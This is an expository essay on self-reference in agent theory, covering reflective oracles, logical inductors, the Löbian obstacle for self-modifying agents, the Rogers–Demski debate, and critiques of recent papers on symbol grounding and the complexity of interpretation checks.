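*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) gives all programs access to one oracle. A program can query it about whether a program M, which may use the same oracle, returns 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less than p. If it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

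Consider a "liar" program that queries an oracle about whether it returns 1 with probability greater than ½, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than ½, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so the program would never return 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than ½, the oracle would always have to answer no, so the program would always return 1, which is also a contradiction. So x must be ½. As with the sentence H, the solution is at the critical value because only there is there any freedom.

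Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. When agents use it to choose their best actions against each other, they play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. In Matching Pennies, for example, each agent chooses heads half the time.

The oracle does not solve the halting problem. If a program might run forever, the oracle picks a value q between the probability that the program returns 1 and one minus the probability that it returns 0. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which uses such oracles in a theory of multi-agent learning, describes how a program can find q by binary search, asking the oracle about ½, then about ¼ or ¾, and so on. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the oracle avoids diagonal contradictions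 because its random answers prevent a program from determining q exactly.

Wyeth and colleagues use a limit-computable reflective oracle to solve the "grain of truth" problem in game theory, which is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies for players who expect their opponents to choose from that class. Their class includes every computable strategy. Even players who know neither the game nor their opponents' strategies can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium.

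*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) applies the idea to an ideal predictor that averages over all hypotheses a program can express, giving simpler ones more weight. With an ordinary deterministic oracle, the best predictor for programs that use the oracle is too complex for those programs to compute. A stronger oracle makes it computable but also adds hypotheses, and no program in the larger class can compute the best predictor for that class. This resembles Tarski's hierarchy of languages. With a reflective oracle, the predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it averages over.

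Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn partial rules. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. The ordinary version of the predictor can fail to learn this rule. The reflective version's class includes a hypothesis that applies the rule to even-numbered bits and copies the predictor's own forecasts for the others. The predictor cannot do much worse than this hypothesis, so it must learn the rule. Its total squared error on the even-numbered bits is finite, with a bound that depends on the length of the rule's shortest description.

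The predictor is also calibrated on every sequence. If its forecasts keep falling well inside some range of probabilities, the suitably weighted frequency of 1s approaches that range. For logical inductors, the corresponding theorem guarantees convergence only if the agent learns the answers quickly enough. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero.

### Confidence and truth

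The semantic map S takes each sentence to its truth value, while P takes it to the agent's confidence in it. Truth and confidence can differ even when the reflection principle holds. If we read the symbol P as the agent's actual probabilities, G is false, yet the agent is certain of it. The agent's theory can also be wrong about matters that don't involve P. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". The 2013 theorem applies to this theory too, and gives an agent that knows its own probabilities almost exactly but is certain of the false axiom. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar distinction between an agent's world-model and the world, using the example of a pizza drone whose map has the wrong labels.

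A logical inductor over PA assigns each sentence a probability that converges to 1 exactly when PA proves the sentence. "PA is consistent" is true but unprovable in PA, so its limiting probability is strictly between 0 and 1. Counting sentences as true when their limiting probability exceeds a lower threshold, such as ½, doesn't define truth either. Arithmetic can define "the probability of x converges to a number above ½", so by Tarski's theorem this formula must misclassify some sentences.

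One reply is that an agent needs only degrees of confidence. MIRI's excerpt argues that an agent must treat most meaningful assertions as uncertain anyway, so "very little is lost" if some sentences have intermediate probabilities. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store an exact model of it. Such an agent can choose an action by comparing expected results, which requires probabilities but no truth predicate.

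This reply is fairly convincing when the agent relies on a helper for particular tasks. For every computable function f, a logical inductor over PA becomes nearly certain by day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols. Any proof the helper produces is finite, so the agent may not need certainty about all proofs. In L′, an agent can state "every sentence that T proves has probability 1", which is true and resembles a soundness statement. But the agent cannot always infer φ from P(⌜φ⌝) = 1, and G is a counterexample. The announcement of the 2013 theorem left open whether the result removes the obstacle that Löb's theorem creates for agents that build successors.

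Infinitesimal errors can also affect decisions. A commenter under the announcement described an agent that chooses between two actions. The first pays $10 if the sentence "my probability for this sentence is less than 0.1" is false and nothing if it is true. The second pays $5. The agent gives the sentence probability 0.1, so the first action is worth $9 on average. But if the agent is certain that it will take the second action, it evaluates the first by dividing one infinitesimal probability by another, and the reflection principle does not limit the result. The agent can therefore believe that the sentence would probably be true if it took the first action, and choose the $5 instead.

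## Judging published arguments about an agent's semantics

Rogers wanted to dissolve a problem about trust between agents by showing that an agent's language L cannot express its own semantic map S. The argument has gaps that can be repaired, but the repaired version does not remove the problem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents much like themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile on a floor. In the simplest design, an agent acts only after proving that the action will achieve its goal. Suppose agent A considers building agent B, which follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory T. A would like to argue as follows:

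1. If B takes an action b, then B has proved in T that b achieves the goal.
2. If T proves that b achieves the goal, then b achieves the goal.
3. So whatever B does will achieve the goal.

A can establish line 1 by reading B's program. But line 2 is an instance of the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves that b achieves the goal. A can therefore approve actions whose proofs it has found itself, but not actions whose proofs B will find later, and B is built to take those later actions.

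Line 2 becomes provable if B uses a weaker theory. For example, A could reason in Peano arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom that PA is sound, and B in PA alone. But B would then have to give its own successor an even weaker theory. A self-modifying agent has the same problem with its future self.

In the 2013 announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky explained why proofs might matter for self-modifying AI. If each self-modification carries an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 modifications is about 63%. Proofs from true axioms add no such risk at each step. Yudkowsky acknowledged that the setting is "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". A commenter objected that one could model self-improving AI in countless other ways and that this one was unlikely to be relevant. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal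 model at least lets people state exactly what it fails to cover.

### Testing Rogers's argument

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues from the premise that S is not in C(U), the collection of concepts built from the universe U. Rogers inferred that no formula of L can have S, or a statement about S, as its meaning.

The argument assumes nothing about what L can express, so it should apply to every language. But it fails for addition-only arithmetic with the even-odd coding. Let the agent's theory consist of all true sentences of that language, which a program can recognise. Then "x is even" expresses both "x codes a theorem" and "x codes a truth". The statement that the agent is sound becomes "every even number is even", which the agent can state and prove.

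One error is in the premise that S is not in C(U). Let U be the natural numbers, and let S take each formula with one free variable to the set of numbers it is true of. The number 2ᵐ × 3ⁿ can code the pair (m, n). Let S* be the set of all numbers 2ᵐ × 3ⁿ such that m codes a formula that is true of n. If "x is even" has code 4 and "x = 3" has code 5, then S* contains 2⁴ × 3⁶ = 11,664, because 6 is even, but not 2⁵ × 3⁶ = 23,328, because 6 is not 3. S* is a set of numbers, so it is in C(U), and it contains all the information in S.

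S itself, and not only its coded copy S*, is in C(U) if C(U) includes a few more levels of sets, because set theory treats a function as a set of pairs. Standard set theory does rule out S being one of its own values, because no set can be a member of itself, a member of a member of itself, and so on. But this is true of every function, so it can't explain why some languages can describe their semantic maps and others can't.

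Even if S* belonged to C(U), that would not settle whether a formula of L defines it. There are uncountably many sets of numbers and only countably many formulas, so most of these sets are not the meaning of any formula. If L is the language of arithmetic, S* is one of them, because satisfaction for L is undefinable in L. A proof of Rogers's claim for a given L must show that no formula of L defines S*.

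### The fallback argument

Rogers later withdrew the premise, conceding that C(U) can contain names of some semantic maps, though it was hard to see how these names would capture the maps' content. Rogers instead proposed the weaker claim that C(U) cannot contain every semantic map, by a diagonal argument, and thought this should be enough.

If U is the natural numbers, even the weaker claim fails for coded maps. The method that turned S into S* turns any map from formulas to sets of numbers into a single set of numbers, with a different set for each map. So a countable language has no more such maps than there are sets of numbers, and C(U) is large enough to contain a distinct coded copy of each map.

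The diagonal argument does work when there are fewer possible contents. If the content of each formula is a single number, Lawvere's theorem implies that numbers cannot name every map from formulas to numbers, because adding one changes every number.

Showing that some map has no name in the agent's language does not show that the agent's own map, S, has none. Arithmetic, for example, can define the set of even numbers even though it cannot define every set of numbers. A proof that S is undefinable has to assume that the language can describe S and derive a contradiction, as Tarski's argument does.

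### The repaired theorem

Rogers uses L for both the agent's language and its proof system. If we call the language L and the proof system T, we can replace the claim with three results. Let L be a classical interpreted language in which every formula with one free variable has a code in the domain.

- **Satisfaction:** no formula of L expresses which objects S assigns to which formulas.
- **Truth:** if L contains arithmetic and the coding is admissible, no formula of L defines the set of sentences that are true under S.
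- **Soundness:** let T contain PA and have axioms that a program can list. If a sentence σ of L is consistent with T, then T + σ does not prove every instance of the soundness schema for T.

The earlier arguments establish the results on satisfaction and truth. The result on soundness is closest to Rogers's conclusion, but it does not follow immediately from the undefinability of truth. If every theorem of T is true, then the formula x = x holds of every theorem, just as a truth predicate would. A proof must therefore rule out the possibility that some sentence expresses soundness without defining truth.

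1. Suppose T + σ proves every instance of the schema. One of them is "if T proves ¬σ, then ¬σ".
2. T + σ also proves σ, so it proves that T does not prove ¬σ.
3. This amounts to the statement that T + σ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. So T + σ is inconsistent, contrary to the assumption about σ.

So if an agent reasons in PA, no single sentence of its language can replace the whole schema, although a sentence σ of the larger language L′, which has a truth predicate for L, can. The proof doesn't apply to this σ because it belongs to L′, and the schema for L has no instance for ¬σ.

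Requiring L to be classical excludes Kripke's language, and the conditions on arithmetic and coding exclude the counterexample about even numbers. If S assigns contents other than sets of objects, the results on satisfaction and truth apply only with a bridge principle connecting those contents to truth.

The repaired theorem doesn't help with the Löbian obstacle. To approve B, agent A needs line 2 of its argument for each action b. Each instance of that line is an ordinary sentence that L can express but T often cannot prove, so the obstacle would remain even if Rogers were right about what L cannot express.

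### Demski's objections

Rogers proposed that an agent hold a "metalogical belief", outside L, that whatever L proves is true under S. Humans rely on their reasoning without having proved it reliable, and Rogers thought an agent could do the same. If it trusts proofs in L in general, it will also trust a helper's proofs. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, disputed this at length in the comments on the post.

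Demski pointed out that Tarski's method gives a stronger system L′ in which one can state the belief as an axiom. The post had claimed that such an axiom automatically makes L′ inconsistent, but this depends on what the axiom covers:

- "T is sound" is a safe axiom. If T is sound, the axiom is true, and the extended theory is sound too.
- "T together with this axiom is sound" is almost never safe. It implies that the extended theory is consistent, so by Gödel's second theorem that theory is inconsistent, unless it is too weak for the theorem to apply.

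Rogers accepted the distinction. But an agent with the safe axiom can trust only helpers that reason in T. It can't trust a copy of itself in the same way, because the copy would also use the axiom.

Rogers answered that the copy's additional beliefs don't matter, because A only has to rely on the copy's proofs in T. The copy could even use inconsistent axioms elsewhere, as long as A accepts only valid proofs in T.

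This works well for proofs that A can inspect. If a helper reports that 8051 is not prime because it equals 83 × 97, A can check the multiplication without trusting the helper. A can work through any such proof in T and reach the conclusion itself, so it never needs the soundness schema. Demski replied that the obstacle concerns proofs that A has not seen. Limiting the helper to T while A uses more is the old solution of building a weaker successor. If A is also limited to T when it decides what to do, it cannot justify building the helper.

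Demski also asked how the metalogical belief would affect what the agent does. Rogers had written that the agent does not change its reasoning. Demski objected that the agent would then behave exactly like the one in the 2013 paper, and the belief would have no effect. Rogers replied that such beliefs are normally implicit. A chess robot's program, for example, doesn't include the assumption that its rules are the correct ones. Such an assumption matters only when the agent applies a finished proof to its environment.

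Demski suggested separating two kinds of belief. An agent "alieves" the principles that guide its actions and "believes" those it explicitly endorses. An agent built on T alieves T but cannot believe that T is sound. Rogers thought no obstacle remained, because an agent could trust another by alieving what the other believes, but Demski thought this only restated the obstacle.

A designer could make the agent act on the belief by adding a rule such as "build any helper that acts only on proofs in T". If T is sound, the rule will not lead to false conclusions about what the helper's actions achieve. But then the designer has judged the helper reliable, and the agent only follows the rule and gains no general method for evaluating successors with other designs.

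They also disagreed about the word "trust". Rogers held that any definition implying that an agent doesn't trust itself must be faulty. Demski defined trust as a willingness to rely on another agent for critical tasks, and held that if an agent lacked it, the fault was in the agent's design. Demski later regretted insisting on a definition that makes the obstacle unavoidable, and noted that the 2013 paper says only that Löb's theorem naively seems to create one. But Demski still did not understand how Rogers's agent would work.

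### The dispute about logical induction

The post also criticised logical inductors for assuming a fixed semantics. Rogers wanted agents to test whether their logic is sound for a particular environment, and to adapt when it is not. For example, the chess agent whose rules omit castling might see its opponent castle. It could then change its rules, change what its formulas refer to, or rely on its old proofs only in positions where castling is impossible.

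Demski answered that logical induction uses no intended semantics, since the algorithm works the same way whether or not PA is about the standard model. Rogers conceded that this is true of the formal results, but argued that the probabilities then measure only confidence in what is provable. Treating them as beliefs about numbers also requires assuming that the rules of proof are sound for numbers.

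This description is too narrow, because logical inductors also give intermediate probabilities to unprovable sentences. But Rogers's concern about unsound rules is justified, since an inductor becomes certain of its theory's axioms even if they are false.

Rogers wanted an agent to test its logic against a semantic map. Demski doubted that an agent could have such a map, because the standard model is infinite and a semantic map usually refers to things the agent cannot check, such as the external world or uncomputable facts about numbers. Demski suggested that humans may not have such a map for arithmetic either, and may be uncertain about which numbers exist, as logical inductors are.

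### Trust without proofs of soundness

More recent work avoids the soundness schema by changing what trust requires. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) count one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their agents choose actions by expected utility and do not need to prove that an action will succeed. The agents use updateless decision theory, in which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

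In one version, the agent chooses a complete policy, which specifies an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues assume that a policy's value depends only on the resulting behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it. The two are equally good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions in one calculation, so no decision has to rely on a later one. They want the trusting agent to be unable to predict what the other will do, as when an agent builds a helper.

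Another version chooses each action separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, red is worth $4 on average and green $2, so it presses red. Demski and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind doesn't prefer to modify itself if such coordination problems never arise. They acknowledge that the result relies too heavily on this assumption, and describe their results as sketches.

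Neither result requires the agent to define truth or to prove that its reasoning is sound. They therefore offer a possible way around the Löbian obstacle, but they don't bear on whether L can express S.

### A proof about symbol grounding

Like Rogers, Liu (2025) tries to derive a limit on meaning from self-reference. *A Unified Formal Theory on the Logical Limits of Symbol Grounding* addresses the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols can get meaning other than through definitions in terms of further symbols. Liu describes a system with a set G of symbols that get their meaning directly from outside. A symbol is groundable if following its definitions leads to at least one member of G. If "red" is in G and "scarlet" is defined as "bright red", then "scarlet" is groundable. "Big" and "large" are not groundable if they are defined only by each other and neither is in G.

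Liu calls a system purely symbolic if G is empty, and argues that such a system, if it contains arithmetic, cannot consistently and completely define which of its sentences are groundable. The proof uses a sentence P equivalent to "P is not groundable". If P is groundable, according to Liu, the system proves ¬P, which is a contradiction. If P is not groundable, the system proves P. In this case Liu describes a "rupture" between what the system proves and what has meaning, but doesn't derive a contradiction.

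The theorem is false. If G is empty, no sentence is groundable, so the formula ¬x = x, which is true of nothing, correctly defines groundability. The system can prove of every sentence that it is not groundable. P is then true, provable and not groundable. So is 0 = 0, and neither case is contradictory.

Liu's appendix constructs a formula for groundability on the grounds that a program can decide it, but a program cannot always do so. A program can check whether one state of a computation leads directly to the next, but it cannot always determine whether a chain of such steps halts, and chains of definitions can be just as difficult. Arithmetic can still define groundability the way it defines provability, and this definability contradicts the theorem.

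The proof would work if it also assumed that groundable sentences are true and that provable sentences are groundable, which are the factivity and necessitation conditions in Montague's theorem. Neither assumption is plausible for groundability. "Snow is scarlet" is meaningful but false, and if G is empty, the provable sentences are not groundable.

Liu also argues that if G is finite but not empty, the system always proves some sentence that G cannot ground. Arithmetic is a counterexample if we treat the symbols in a sentence as its definition. With variables built as before, arithmetic has only finitely many basic symbols. If G contains all of them, every sentence is groundable, and P is a false sentence that the system refutes. Liu misses this possibility by again treating groundable sentences as true.

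Liu concludes from this result that no fixed algorithm can carry out grounding, and the conclusion has no other support. Liu argues in part that a general rule for grounding sentences would connect P to a member of G, and so make P false after the system had proved it. But P is about the definitions before the change, and it remains true of them, just as "White has 16 pieces" remains true of the opening position after White loses a pawn.

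Definitions alone may well be unable to give symbols meaning, but Liu's framework assumes this from the start, because it counts every symbol as ungroundable when G is empty.

### A proof about the cost of checking an interpretation

In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2026) asks whether an AI system can verify that it has interpreted its rules correctly. In Young's model, each ambiguous term has two possible meanings, and constraints exclude some combinations of meanings. The task is to determine whether any combination satisfies all the constraints.

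Young's example has three terms:

| Term | One meaning | Other meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

A system that provides what users request must record conversations, because it needs the history. A system that actively corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests, because corrections may conflict with requests. These two constraints leave five of the eight combinations.

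Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. The proof turns each true-or-false variable in a standard logic puzzle into an ambiguous term, and each condition into a constraint. The number of combinations doubles with each added term.

This result concerns how much computation the problem takes. A program can always solve it by trying every combination, so the problem is decidable and definable in arithmetic. The self-reference in Young's model doesn't change this and involves no diagonal argument, because the statement to be verified, "some interpretation of my terms satisfies all my constraints", is true exactly when the constraints have a solution.

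Young infers that a system that responds quickly to complex rules cannot be verifying its interpretation completely. This inference depends on the widely held assumption that P does not equal NP, and it applies only to hard cases, since three terms need at most eight checks. Young replies that safety depends on the worst case, because attackers search for the inputs that are hardest for the system. Young suggests making verification easier by writing rules that overlap as little as possible, so that the meaning of one term places few restrictions on the others.

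Even a successful check would not show that the system has the meanings its designers intended. In the example, five combinations of meanings remain, and each of the three terms has both of its meanings in at least one of them. Young therefore proposes a stricter test of whether all permitted interpretations agree on the terms that matter for safety, and conjectures that this is harder still. If the interpretations disagree, Young recommends that the system stop or ask a human which one is right.
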